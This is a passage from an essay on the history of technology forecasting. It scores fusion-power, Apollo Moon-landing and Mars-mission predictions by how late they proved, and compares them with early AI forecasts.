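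In August the team switched from ordinary hydrogen to deuterium. On the evening of 30 August they detected large numbers of neutrons, which deuterium nuclei give off when they fuse. The work was secret, but the news leaked, and in November a spokesman for Britain's atomic energy authority hinted that the team had achieved fusion. The government called a press conference for 24 January 1958, and 400 journalists came.

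Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Harwell, first said that the team had detected about as many neutrons as it would expect from thermonuclear reactions (fusion caused by heat), but that nobody had proved heat was the cause. When reporters pressed him for a plainer answer, he eventually said he was "90 percent certain". The next morning, the *Daily Sketch* printed "A Sun of our own!"

Lyman Spitzer, the astrophysicist who founded the American fusion programme, had already published his doubts in *Nature* alongside the ZETA results. He thought the reported figures contradicted theory and that some unknown mechanism must be at work. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, was blunter. He had seen neutrons in a pinch experiment and traced them to instabilities in the plasma. Less than four months after the press conference, Harwell announced that ZETA's neutrons also came from instabilities.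 These had produced strong electric fields that accelerated some of the nuclei, which gave off neutrons when they hit others. The neutrons were therefore not evidence that the plasma as a whole was hot enough for fusion.

Accounts differ on how much to blame Cockcroft. The IAEA booklet calls his 90% a reasonable, honest estimate. Bas Pease, a later director of Britain's fusion laboratory, was harsher. In his foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945* (1993), he wrote that excitement had overridden the judgement of the people in command. Being wrong once at 90% confidence doesn't show that Cockcroft's estimate was unreasonable. But Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic project, had lectured at Harwell in 1956 on Soviet pinch experiments, so the physicists there had some reason to be suspicious.

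Like the Georgetown translation demonstration of 1954, ZETA made a technology look much closer than it was. Physicists could investigate where ZETA's neutrons came from and corrected the mistake within months, while the government took twelve years to reassess machine translation.

### Why the plasma escaped

Early designers hoped that plasma would leak out of a magnetic field only slowly, by what physicists call classical diffusion. A particle spirals around a field line until it collides with another particle, and the collision shifts it sideways by about the width of its spiral. A stronger field makes the spirals tighter, so doubling the field should cut the leakage to a quarter. Hot particles also collide less often, so the leakage should slow as the plasma gets hotter. On these assumptions, developing a reactor mostly meant building a larger and hotter machine.

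Real plasmas twisted, kinked and hit the walls. Even when physicists suppressed the worst of these movements, smaller fluctuations carried heat and particles out much faster than classical theory allowed. The losses roughly followed a formula that the physicist David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s,

$$D \approx \frac{T}{16B}$$

where $D$ measures how fast particles spread, in square metres per second, $T$ is the temperature in electronvolts (one electronvolt is about 11,600 degrees), and $B$ is the magnetic field in tesla. Under this formula, heating the plasma makes it leak faster, and doubling the field only halves the leak. For a plasma at 10,000 electronvolts in a 5-tesla field, $D$ is 125. If the plasma is 2 metres in radius, the confinement time is roughly the radius squared divided by $D$, or about 0.03 seconds. That is some thirty times too short for a reactor.

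The early fusion physicists, like the early AI researchers, extrapolated before they had seen how quickly the difficulty would grow. At a fusion conference in Salzburg in 1961, Artsimovich called their original belief in a smooth path to high temperatures "as unfounded as the sinner's hope of entering Paradise without passing through Purgatory". Spitzer went through eight versions of his machine, the stellarator, before he retired from active fusion work in 1967, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was describing doughnut-shaped pinches, once a large part of the world's fusion research, as "hopelessly unstable", and said that theoretical calculations had predicted this.

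The first big improvement came from the Soviet Union in August 1968, when Artsimovich's group reported that a machine called T-3 had held a plasma of about 10 million degrees for much longer than Bohm's formula allowed. T-3 was a tokamak, which combines a current through the plasma with a strong magnetic field along its doughnut-shaped chamber. A British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the temperature in 1969, and laboratories around the world started building tokamaks.

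### Forecasts from 1958 to 1968

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made their fusion research public in September 1958, at the second Geneva conference on atomic energy, and found that they had all run into the same instabilities. Most of the scientists there thought practical fusion power was many years away, according to Time's *Monster Conference* (1958), but Bhabha kept to the date he had forecast.

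Peter Thonemann, who had begun Harwell's fusion research, expected physicists to learn within ten years whether fusion could generate electricity. If it could, they would need another ten to learn whether it was worth the cost. Cockcroft agreed, more cautiously, in his summary of the conference. He said that break-even, where fusion produces as much energy as goes in, "may well take ten years", and that the economic question would take at least ten more.

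Edward Teller, who had led much of the work on the American hydrogen bomb, thought controlled fusion was possible but did not expect it to have practical importance in the twentieth century. He added that this might be much too conservative and that he might be proved wrong within a decade. He compared fusion research to the study of flight a century earlier, when nobody understood turbulent air. He also expected neutrons and gamma rays to damage the reactor's materials, which would make the energy very expensive. Teller was right about the date, but his argument about cost remains untested because confinement has been the main obstacle so far and nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

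Amasa Bishop, who had directed the American programme, was more hopeful. In the late 1950s he wrote that with hard work and some luck it seemed reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two" (quoted in Arnoux 2014, *When fusion was almost there*). By 1966 he was much more careful. That year's Atomic Energy Commission report, which he co-wrote, calls it impossible to predict the outcome of fusion research in detail.

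In a 1958 internal memo, Henri de Laboulaye, a deputy director general of the IAEA, told his chief that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the existing approaches would work at all. He also said that the conference had confirmed this openly, so the memo is poor evidence that the scientists were hiding doubts about their forecasts from the public. Lawson, who died in 2008, recalled in 2005 that he had known he would not live to see fusion power, although most people said it was about 20 years away.

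At the 1964 New York World's Fair, General Electric fired a small fusion device every few minutes, with a flash and a loud bang, and many visitors left thinking that fusion electricity was close. The company had never given the public a date, and when it reviewed its fusion research a year later, it concluded that an economically successful power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The German physicist Eduard Hintz, who attended the 1958 conference as a young researcher, gave a simpler explanation for the forecasts in an interview for the IAEA booklet. He said that journalists would not accept "we don't know", so scientists said "20 years or more", because nobody could predict that far ahead. Looking back, he thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all. If he is right, "twenty years" often meant little more than "not soon". The same may be true of the many AI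 forecasts of 15 to 25 years.

In February 1968 David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. His forecast, reprinted in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming 2018), implies a date between about 1993 and 2003. He made it six months before the Soviet announcement about T-3, yet the American planners of 1976, who had the tokamak, chose a date in the same range.

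The planning fallacy fits this history only partly. Bishop was an optimistic insider, but Bhabha was optimistic without having a fusion machine of his own, and the most persistent doubters included Teller, Artsimovich and Lawson, who had all worked on fusion.

### The 1976 plan

After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States greatly increased its fusion budget. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five possible funding levels, called "Logics", and forecast when a demonstration reactor would run under each. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the years from 1978 until the reactor's start.

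| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II: moderately expanding | Early 21st century (costed to 2005) | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s (costed to 1993) | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

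Logic III, the reference case, called for a large tokamak, TFTR, in 1981, then a machine to test ignition (a reaction that keeps itself hot) later in the 1980s, an experimental reactor producing net electricity by the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. Logics II, III and IV cost nearly the same, so the planners were treating fusion as a roughly fixed amount of work that the government could fund over a shorter or longer period.

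The planners allowed for setbacks. If the 1979 review led them to postpone choosing the next large machine, the demonstration reactor could slip from 1998 to 2004, and if the physics results were poor, they would reassess the whole approach. But they still took an inside view, building the schedule from 21 technical elements, such as heating, superconducting magnets and materials, all of which had to be ready for the final reactor. Even if each element independently had a 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 21 would be is $0.95^{21}$, or about 34%.

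Congress adopted much the same goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The Act called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort leading to a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but Congress still had to approve the money each year. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), President Reagan declared the energy crisis over when he took office in January 1981, and the government never carried out the Act's provisions. Stephen Dean had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan.

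Spending under Logic III was due to peak in 1995, at $1,041 million in 1978 dollars. Congress provided $365 million that year, worth $150 million to $200 million in 1978 dollars, or about a sixth of the planned amount. Even Logic II called for $600 million. US funding had ended up closest to Logic I, which the planners had warned might never produce a practical system.

### Would the money have been enough?

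Dean has argued for decades that the planned funding would have produced a reactor. In the introduction to *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, published in 2002, he blames a "weak-willed government" for failing to fund a technology that he says had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years. He was defending his own plan, but the planners did state their funding condition in advance, and the government didn't meet it, so the failure to build a reactor by 1998 doesn't refute the Logic III forecast. This defence doesn't apply to the forecasts by Bhabha, Bishop and Rose, which, at least as reported, had no funding condition.

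A forecast that has not been refuted can still be wrong, so the best evidence comes from the projects that governments did fund. The record of TFTR, one of these, supports Dean. Its planners expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, a lateness ratio of about 1.2. Britain hosted a similar European machine, JET, and Japan built JT-60. Within three years these machines had raised the product $n\tau$ to 300 times T-3's value. In the 1990s they came within a factor of ten of what a power plant needs, though only in short pulses.

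Other evidence suggests that 1998 was too early at any budget. When physicists began heating medium-sized tokamaks strongly in the early 1980s, the plasma again leaked much faster. A German team discovered a better mode of operation in 1982, but nobody could have scheduled that discovery.

The planners also underestimated costs. They budgeted $800 million, in 1978 dollars, to build an experimental reactor that would produce net electricity. By 1997 the estimate for ITER, which would produce no electricity, was $11.4 billion, or around $5 billion in 1978 dollars. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the planners budgeted operations separately, but accounting is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

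The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is another useful test because the government kept funding it as part of its nuclear weapons programme. NIF uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel instead of holding a plasma with magnets. In 2004 Dean wrote that its goal was ignition around 2010. NIF achieved ignition in December 2022, so the forecast has a lateness ratio of 3.0 despite the continued funding.

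The lack of money was only partly bad luck. Dean himself notes that many scientists criticised the tokamak's complexity and likely cost, and that their revolt in the early 1990s slowed the American programme further. Legislators will probably cut the budget when progress is slow and oil is cheap, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for that too. More money would probably have produced a demonstration reactor sooner, but Logic III was unlikely to produce one by 1998.

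In 1990 a government panel proposed 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, 27 years later than the date in the 1976 plan. The panel assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but it fell to $244 million.

### Is fusion always 30 years away?

An old joke is that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested it on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded the forecast number of years until a demonstration or commercial plant in each publication and fitted curves to the results. On the curve for demonstration plants, the expected wait rose from about 19 years in the early 1990s to 28 in the early 2000s, then fell to about 18 by 2022. They concluded that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

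The data are too weak for that conclusion. Takeda and colleagues searched for phrases such as "years away", and they counted many versions of the joke as sincere estimates, including one writer's remark that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy. They also recorded Dean's history of the American programme as a 2005 forecast of a demonstration plant in 20 years. But the 2025 date came from the 1990 panel, and Dean mentioned it while explaining that the funding never arrived. The straight-line trends towards shorter waits were not statistically significant. Only the curved trends were, and they mainly show that expected waits grew longer before they grew shorter.

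The review can't show how accurate the pioneers were, because it measures what people expected rather than what happened, and the earliest publication it covers dates from 1986, eleven years after Bhabha's deadline. The earlier forecasts suggest that the joke has some basis, since they put fusion 20 years away in 1955 (Bhabha), 25 to 35 in 1968 (Rose), 22 in 1976 (the reference plan) and about 20 in 1980 (Congress).

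Recent private schedules are more ambitious. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and most private fusion companies have given dates in the 2030s. In 2018 ITER's managers planned to switch the machine on in 2025, but in 2024 they postponed the start of research to 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium to 2039.

### Scoring the forecasts

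Bhabha's score depends heavily on what he meant by releasing fusion energy "in a controlled manner". If a brief laboratory reaction is enough, his forecast was met early, because Hintz's group at Jülich produced a thermonuclear plasma at 100 million degrees in 1971. That gives a ratio of 0.8. If the reaction had to produce substantial power, the ratio is 1.8, because the best date is 1991, when JET reached about 2 megawatts using fuel containing tritium.

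If ignition at NIF counts as fulfilling Bhabha's forecast, the ratio is 3.35. The fusion reactions there released about 3 megajoules after the lasers delivered about 2 to the target, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. If the forecast requires a fusion plant that supplies electricity to a grid, the ratio is at least 3.6, because no plant does so as of December 2026. This second reading is the fairest, because Bhabha said his method would solve the world's energy problem for ever, and in 1958 he was still predicting electricity by 1975.

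| Forecast | Interval (years) | Position in December 2026 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha 1955: fusion electricity | 20 | Not yet | At least 3.6 |
| Bishop, late 1950s: full-scale power-producing device | 20 | Not yet | At least 3.4 |
| Cockcroft 1958: break-even | 10 | 2022, counting only the energy the lasers delivered | 6.4 |
| Teller 1958: no practical importance before 2001 | 42 | Correct | None |
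| Rose 1968: fusion on the grid | 35 | Not yet | At least 1.7 |
| Plan of 1976: demonstration reactor, if funded | 22 | Condition not met | None |
| Act of 1980: demonstration plant, if funded | 20 | Condition not met | None |

If their funding conditions were ignored, the 1976 plan and the 1980 Act would both score at least 2.3. The other missed forecasts are capability errors, since nobody has yet built a fusion power station at any price.

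Cockcroft scores worst, although he sounded much more careful than Bhabha. He said only that an intermediate step "may well take ten years". Bhabha was forecasting a working power plant, but his ratio is lower because he allowed twice as long and because his score will keep rising until somebody connects a fusion plant to the grid.

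## The Apollo Moon landing, a deadline that was met

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969. The deadline allowed about 8.6 years and the landing took about 8.2, a lateness ratio of 0.95. In the same period, fusion and AI researchers were missing their dates by factors of two or more. Part of the reason for the difference is that Kennedy's date was only one of about ten that American planners proposed between 1958 and 1961, and the others ranged from 1965 to the mid-1970s.

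### The estimates before Kennedy's speech

The earliest dates came from the armed services. In April 1958, six months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Air Force proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. Wernher von Braun, then an Army rocket engineer, gave August 1966 as the landing date in a report the same year. In 1959 an Army study called Project Horizon scheduled the first crew for April 1965. Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, a chapter of his 1970 book on Kennedy's decision, suggests that these dates were unrealistic because the services were trying to sell the idea. Bernard Schriever, the general whose staff wrote the Air Force plan, told Logsdon that "we had no military arguments" for going.

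NASA, the civilian space agency that opened in October 1958, was more cautious. In August 1959, a panel of its spacecraft designers assumed that 1970 was a suitable target. But the ten-year plan that NASA headquarters drew up that December put the landing some time after 1970, according to *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979). Logsdon thinks the planners had the mid-1970s in mind. They assumed that NASA's budget would peak at about $1.6 billion in 1967.

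When President Eisenhower learned of these plans in 1960, he had his science adviser set up a panel under the chemist Donald Hornig to study them. The panel concluded in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) that a landing could not come until "about 1975". To estimate the cost, it used a rule of thumb from past programmes that cost is roughly proportional to the empty weight of the rocket and its payload. A landing seemed to need a rocket called Nova, about six times as heavy as Saturn, the largest rocket NASA was developing. The panel therefore took Saturn's yearly costs, shifted them seven years later and multiplied them by six, or by four to allow for engineering that Nova could reuse. This gave an estimate of $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for Saturn.

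This was an outside view of the cost, but the date had a weaker basis. It followed largely from the assumption that Nova would run seven years behind Saturn, and that gap depended on how fast the government chose to spend. Eisenhower said he was not about to "hock his jewels" to send men to the Moon.

Less than eight weeks later, a NASA committee under the engineer George Low was much more hopeful. *Project Apollo*, a later essay for NASA by Logsdon, quotes the committee's finding that a safe flight required "no invention or breakthrough" and that NASA could land on the Moon between 1968 and 1971. (*Chariots for Apollo* gives the range as 1968 to 1970.) The committee put the cost at about $7 billion. In March 1961 Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, argued that extra money would bring the first landing forward from 1973 to 1970.

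On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", and NASA told Johnson that an accelerated effort might allow a first attempt at a landing in 1967. The estimate had moved from about 1975 to 1967 in a little over four months. The planners could now assume far more money, and nobody had made a discovery in that time that would explain the change.

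### The margin in the public date

Kennedy could have set 1967 as the deadline for the Moon landing. According to *The NASA Position*, a short history of the decision, NASA's new administrator, James Webb, suggested the end of the decade instead because he knew how often space projects ran late. This gave his engineers about two more years, but the date still shocked some of them. Robert Gilruth, whose group was to develop the spacecraft, heard Kennedy's speech over an aircraft radio, and Hansen's *Enchanted Rendezvous* describes him as "aghast".

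Inside NASA the target remained 1967. In *The Journey to Tranquility Base*, the blogger tgangale1 (2019) traced the planned landing date through dozens of NASA planning documents, starting with a schedule of 5 December 1961 that put the landing in mid-1967. In November 1962 Webb wrote to Kennedy that NASA's schedules set a target of late 1967 for a landing attempt. The December 1961 schedule allowed about 5.6 years, and the work took 7.6, or 1.4 times as long. That ratio falls between those for the TFTR fusion machine (1.2) and the Waterloo students' theses (1.6), so NASA's engineers seem to have been about as overoptimistic as other people planning their own work.

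NASA met the deadline because Webb's margin of two and a half years, from mid-1967 to the end of 1969, was just large enough. On the day of Kennedy's speech, mid-1967 was 6.1 years away, and the end of 1969 was about 40% further off. The landing took about a third longer than the 6.1 years, so a one-year margin would have been too short.

The schedule slipped well before the programme's worst accident. According to tgangale1, the expected landing date moved from October 1967 to October 1968 during 1963, then came forward to March 1968 and stayed there until the end of 1966. On 27 January 1967, a fire in a spacecraft on the launch pad killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. By November 1967, NASA expected the landing phase to begin in December 1969, which left no margin before the end-of-decade deadline.

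### The cost

The planners were much less accurate about cost. In 1970 Logsdon put Apollo's cost at $24 billion, 16 times the Air Force's 1958 estimate and about 3.4 times the Low committee's, though the second comparison is slightly unfair because the committee counted spending only up to 1968. Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, had guessed $15 billion in November 1960. The lowest total from Hornig's panel, including Saturn, was $33.5 billion, which was too high but closer than the Low committee's estimate, as one would expect if the outside view corrects for overoptimism.

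| Source of estimate | Landing date | Estimated cost | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, April 1958 | End of 1965 | $1.5 billion | 1.5 |
| Von Braun, 1958 | August 1966 | $17.2 billion for all US space work to 1970 | 1.4 |
| Army, June 1959 | April 1965 | $6 billion, with a lunar outpost | 1.7 |
| NASA designers, August 1959 | 1970 | None | 0.9 |
| NASA plan, December 1959 | Mid-1970s | None | 0.6 |
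| Hornig panel, December 1960 | About 1975 | $33.5 billion to $46 billion | 0.6 |
| Low committee, February 1961 | 1968 to 1971 | $7 billion | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| NASA, April 1961 | 1967 | $33.7 billion for all NASA work to 1970 | 1.3 |
| Kennedy, May 1961 | End of 1969 | None | 0.95 |
| NASA schedule, December 1961 | Mid-1967 | None | 1.4 |

Low's committee got the date right but badly underestimated the cost. When the work proved harder than expected, Congress provided the extra money. NASA's budget for 1967 was almost $5 billion, about three times what the 1959 plan had assumed, and at its peak Apollo took 32% of all federal spending on research and development, according to Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, his memoir of the programme. American fusion researchers, by contrast, got far less than their planners had called for. If Congress had held NASA to $7 billion, the landing would almost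 certainly have come after 1969, and Low's forecast would have been too early, as Bhabha's was.

### What the engineers could calculate

Money could buy time because the engineers knew fairly well what they had to build. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out the basic law of rocketry by 1898. If a rocket weighs $m_0$ with its fuel and $m_1$ without it, then

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

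where $\Delta v$ is the change in speed and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. Going down to the Moon's surface from a low orbit and back up again takes about 4 kilometres per second in total. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the ratio is $e^{4/3}$, or about 3.8, so every tonne that makes the round trip needs nearly three tonnes of fuel.

Planners could calculate how far they were from being able to land on the Moon. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that the Low committee found a landing required sending 27,200 to 36,300 kilograms away from the Earth, while the best Saturn then planned could send 7,000 to 8,000. NASA therefore needed to send roughly four or five times as much, either with a larger rocket or by launching several rockets and joining their loads in orbit.

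NASA had no agreed design when Kennedy spoke. Its engineers expected to fly straight to the surface on a Nova rocket. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, argued for leaving the main ship in orbit around the Moon and landing in a small, separate craft. Not having to land the fuel and equipment for the journey home saved enough weight for a single Saturn V rocket to launch the whole mission. NASA made the final choice of this plan only in November 1962, after Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had opposed it for months.

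The choice of approach probably decided whether NASA would meet the deadline. tgangale1 describes a deliberately conservative comparison that two NASA planners made in June 1962. They expected a landing in October 1968 by Houbolt's method, in January 1969 by assembling the mission in Earth orbit, and in February 1970 by direct flight. By their estimate, direct flight, which NASA had preferred in May 1961, would have missed the deadline even if nothing had gone wrong. The planners could estimate a weight and a date for each approach before NASA built any of them.

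They could also divide the work into parts and test many of them separately. By the end of 1961 NASA had chosen different companies for the spacecraft and for the first and third stages of the rocket, and the spacecraft's builder had chosen others for the radio, the air supply and the parachutes. *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Ertel and Morse, 1969) also lists steel dummies for drop tests and a small rocket for testing the escape system. Astronauts practised meeting another craft in Earth orbit during the Gemini programme. The astronomer Thomas Gold had warned that a lander might sink into deep dust, but in June 1966 an unmanned probe, Surveyor, landed without trouble.

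Separate parts also made it easier to rearrange the schedule. In August 1968 the lunar lander was too far behind schedule for its planned December test. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without it and dropped a later test in high Earth orbit, which kept the landing on schedule for July 1969. The 1967 fire shows the limits of this approach, because it broke out in an assembled spacecraft during a ground test.

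Everyone could tell whether NASA had succeeded in landing people on the Moon. This was partly Kennedy's doing. Seamans recalls that when Kennedy asked Webb in November 1962 whether the landing was NASA's top priority, Webb said no and named preeminence in space instead. A forecast of "preeminence" by 1970 would have been about as hard to judge as Minsky's forecast that AI would be "substantially solved".

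### Sceptics who were wrong about money

Some contemporaries made the opposite mistake and thought the Moon was further out of reach than it was. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, dismissed space travel as "utter bilge". He also said that he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money, though people often quote him as an expert who misjudged what was technically possible. Eisenhower also objected to the cost, which was enormous. Logsdon writes that as late as March 1961, very few people in Washington expected space policy to change direction as soon as it did.

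These sceptics were more wrong about the government's willingness to pay than about the technology. They made a deployment error in reverse, because the government funded something they had expected it to refuse. Hornig's panel made a similar mistake about the date. Its members were outsiders and were more cautious than Low's committee, which fits the planning fallacy, but NASA's insiders had been just as cautious in their 1959 plan, when they expected a small budget.

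### A commitment rather than a forecast

Kennedy's speech set a goal and was not a forecast. His government spent $24 billion on reaching that goal, so its success is little evidence of anyone's ability to predict technology. But Kennedy relied on forecasts by Low, Seamans and von Braun, and those can be scored. Low's forecast was conditional on funding. Congress provided more than he had assumed, and the landing came within his predicted range.

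A commitment does not guarantee success either. A Soviet government decree of February 1967 scheduled a cosmonaut's Moon landing for September 1968, according to tgangale1. Soviet engineers worked with the same physics and had a clear goal, but their Moon rocket, the N-1, exploded and no cosmonaut ever landed there. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, had told Kennedy in April 1961 that a $40 billion crash programme would have only an even chance of beating the Soviets.

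A stronger objection is that Kennedy chose the Moon because his advisers thought the United States could get there. He wanted a contest the country could win. NASA told Johnson that it had no chance of being first with a multi-person laboratory in orbit. Von Braun pointed out that a landing required a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's existing ones, so both countries would have to build a new one. A deadline for a goal chosen this way should be easier to meet than one for fusion power or human-level AI, which researchers pursued for their value, whether or not anyone knew how to achieve them.

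People also remember Kennedy's deadline because NASA met it. Hardly anyone quotes the Air Force's estimate of 1965 or the Army's plan for 64 Saturn launches in a single year. The armed services' three estimates in the table were all too early, and space planners' forecasts for Mars landings and Moon bases were much further off. Apollo is therefore poor evidence that aerospace engineers forecast better than AI researchers, though it is better evidence about the conditions under which a forecast can succeed.

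### AI in the 1960s

AI researchers had few of these conditions. Chess offered a fixed goal that anyone could check, but reaching it still took four times as long as Simon predicted, so a clear goal was not enough. Fusion researchers could measure how far they were from their goal, but they couldn't work out what machine would reach it.

Human-level AI had no agreed design and no such measure. NASA had three approaches to reaching the Moon, and engineers could compare their weights on paper. AI researchers worked on proving theorems, playing chess or translating Russian without knowing whether any of these led to general intelligence. The Low committee could use Saturn's 7,000 kilograms to work out what fraction of the job was done, but nobody could do the same for AI when the Logic Theorist had proved 38 theorems.

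More money would probably have helped AI less than it helped Apollo. NASA spent its money building parts it knew it needed in parallel, whereas the Georgetown translation team, even with a large grant, didn't yet know which parts to build. The Moon landing was also easier to forecast. Low's committee could narrow it to a period of about four years, while McCarthy thought in 1972 that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred.

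## Mars landings, Moon bases and space colonies

On 4 August 1969, eleven days after the first Moon crew came home, Wernher von Braun proposed that NASA land people on Mars in August 1982. Fifteen years earlier, he had told readers of the American magazine *Collier's* that people would not be ready for the journey for nearly a century. Apollo had shown that engineers could get a crew to another world and a government would pay for it. NASA's planners then forecast Moon bases, Mars landings and routine space travel within about a decade, much as Simon had forecast machines that could do any work on the basis of a program that proved theorems.

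### Von Braun's Mars plans

Von Braun planned his first Mars expedition in the late 1940s and published the plan in English in 1953 as *The Mars Project*. It called for ten ships and a crew of at least 70, according to Platoff's *Eyes on the Red Planet* (2001). Reusable ferry rockets would carry 37,000 tons of material into Earth orbit in 950 flights of about 39 tons each. He planned 46 ferries, with six always out of service. The other 40 would each fly every ten days, so together they could make 960 flights in eight months. He wanted to prove that ordinary chemical fuels were enough for the expedition, and he left open whether people could survive three years in space.

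In *Collier's* in April 1954, Wernher von Braun said he expected a long wait before people went to Mars because it was unclear whether a crew could withstand the trip. Weightlessness would waste their muscles, cosmic rays might harm them, and they would have to share a small space for years. He called the human being "the unknown quantity, the weak spot" of the expedition. He expected people to learn much of what they needed over the next 25 years by building a space station and exploring the Moon.

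David Portree's history *Humans to Mars* describes the much faster plan of 1969. Two ships with nuclear rocket engines, each carrying six people, would leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981, reach Mars on 9 August 1982 and return on 14 August 1983. Three astronauts would spend 30 to 60 days on the surface. Each ship would weigh 800 tons at departure, three quarters of it hydrogen, and 80 tons at the end of the trip. NASA's wider programme included a Moon base in 1978, and von Braun thought a 50-person base on Mars might follow in 1989.

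Little had happened since 1954 to settle von Braun's doubts about the crew. The longest spaceflight had lasted 14 days, and the new plan would keep twelve people in space for 640. But he now had the Saturn V rocket and a plan to promote. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, thought of him as the agency's "big gun" and wanted a Mars proposal that would exploit the excitement over Apollo 11, which von Braun's team put together in a few weeks. The need to win support can't fully explain his change of view, though, because he had written the *Collier's* articles to win support for spaceflight too.

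### The Space Task Group's timetables

Von Braun was speaking to the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew that President Nixon had asked to advise on what should follow Apollo. In its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (Space Task Group, 1969), published on 15 September, the group concluded that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. It also set out what NASA could do at different budgets. NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year.

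| Programme | First Mars expedition | NASA's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pace | 1981 | More than the group thought available |
| Option I | Mid-1980s | $8 billion to $10 billion in 1980 |
| Option II | 1986 | Nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | No date | $5.7 billion in 1976 |
| Lowest level | None, and no crewed flights after the Apollo programmes | $2 billion to $3 billion |

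Time's *The Price of Mars* gave the dates for the three options as 1983, 1986 and some time after 1990. Agnew and Paine both recommended Option II.

Nixon chose none of them. In March 1970 he said only that "we will eventually send men to explore the planet Mars". NASA permanently closed the Saturn V production line and cancelled three Moon landings. In January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, the only part of the group's plan to survive, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. President Reagan approved a space station in 1984, and its first piece reached orbit in 1998. Von Braun had expected NASA's budget to reach $7 billion in 1975, but it was about $3.2 billion.

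The planners had plenty of warning that support for a Mars mission was weak. A poll taken around the time of the Moon landing found 53% of Americans against a Mars mission and 39% in favour. Nine days after the landing, Senator Clinton Anderson, who had protected the nuclear rocket programme for years, said it was not the time to commit to Mars. Von Braun told the historian John Logsdon that summer that Apollo had spoiled people at NASA, who were waiting for another Kennedy to offer them another planet.

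### Was money all that was missing?

The Space Task Group described its 1981 date for a Mars mission as "limited, not by funds, but by technology", which implies that NASA could have met it if Congress had paid. The 1969 forecasts depended on budgets that never came. Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026) also denies that the obstacle is technical, and blames bureaucracy.

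There are still good reasons to doubt the dates. The Planetary Society's *Are we ready to send humans to Mars?* concentrates on one of them, the limits of the human body. The longest single spaceflight so far, by the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov in 1994 and 1995, lasted 437 days. He came back in fair health, so von Braun's 640-day trip may be survivable, but nobody could have known that in time to design a ship for 1981. The ship's air and water systems would also have had to run for all 640 days without deliveries of spare parts, which space stations still depend on.

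Radiation is a less certain objection, because a government in a hurry might have accepted the risk. An instrument that travelled to Mars with the Curiosity rover in 2011 and 2012 measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day. At that rate, a 640-day voyage would give each astronaut nearly 1.2 sieverts, about twice what NASA now allows over a career. That dose would probably raise the risk of dying from cancer by around five percentage points.

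Landing was harder than it looked in the 1950s, when von Braun considered giving his landing craft wings. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found that the Martian atmosphere was far thinner than astronomers had believed. Air resistance slows a craft at a rate of

$$a = \frac{\rho v^2 C A}{2m}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $A$ the area of the heat shield, $m$ the mass, and $C$ a number that depends on the shape. If engineers double every dimension of a craft, its mass grows eightfold but its area only fourfold, so it slows half as quickly. The heaviest thing anyone has landed on Mars is the one-tonne rover Perseverance, whose capsule carried about 200 kilograms for each square metre of heat shield. Von Braun's lander weighed 47.5 tons. With the 30-foot shield that the manufacturer North American Rockwell had designed for a similar craft, it would have carried around 700.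 The company planned to use a parachute, then a large balloon, then rocket engines. This might well have worked, but it would have taken years of tests.

Delays also cost more on the way to Mars than on the way to the Moon. Ships can leave on an economical route only when the two planets are suitably placed, which happens once in every

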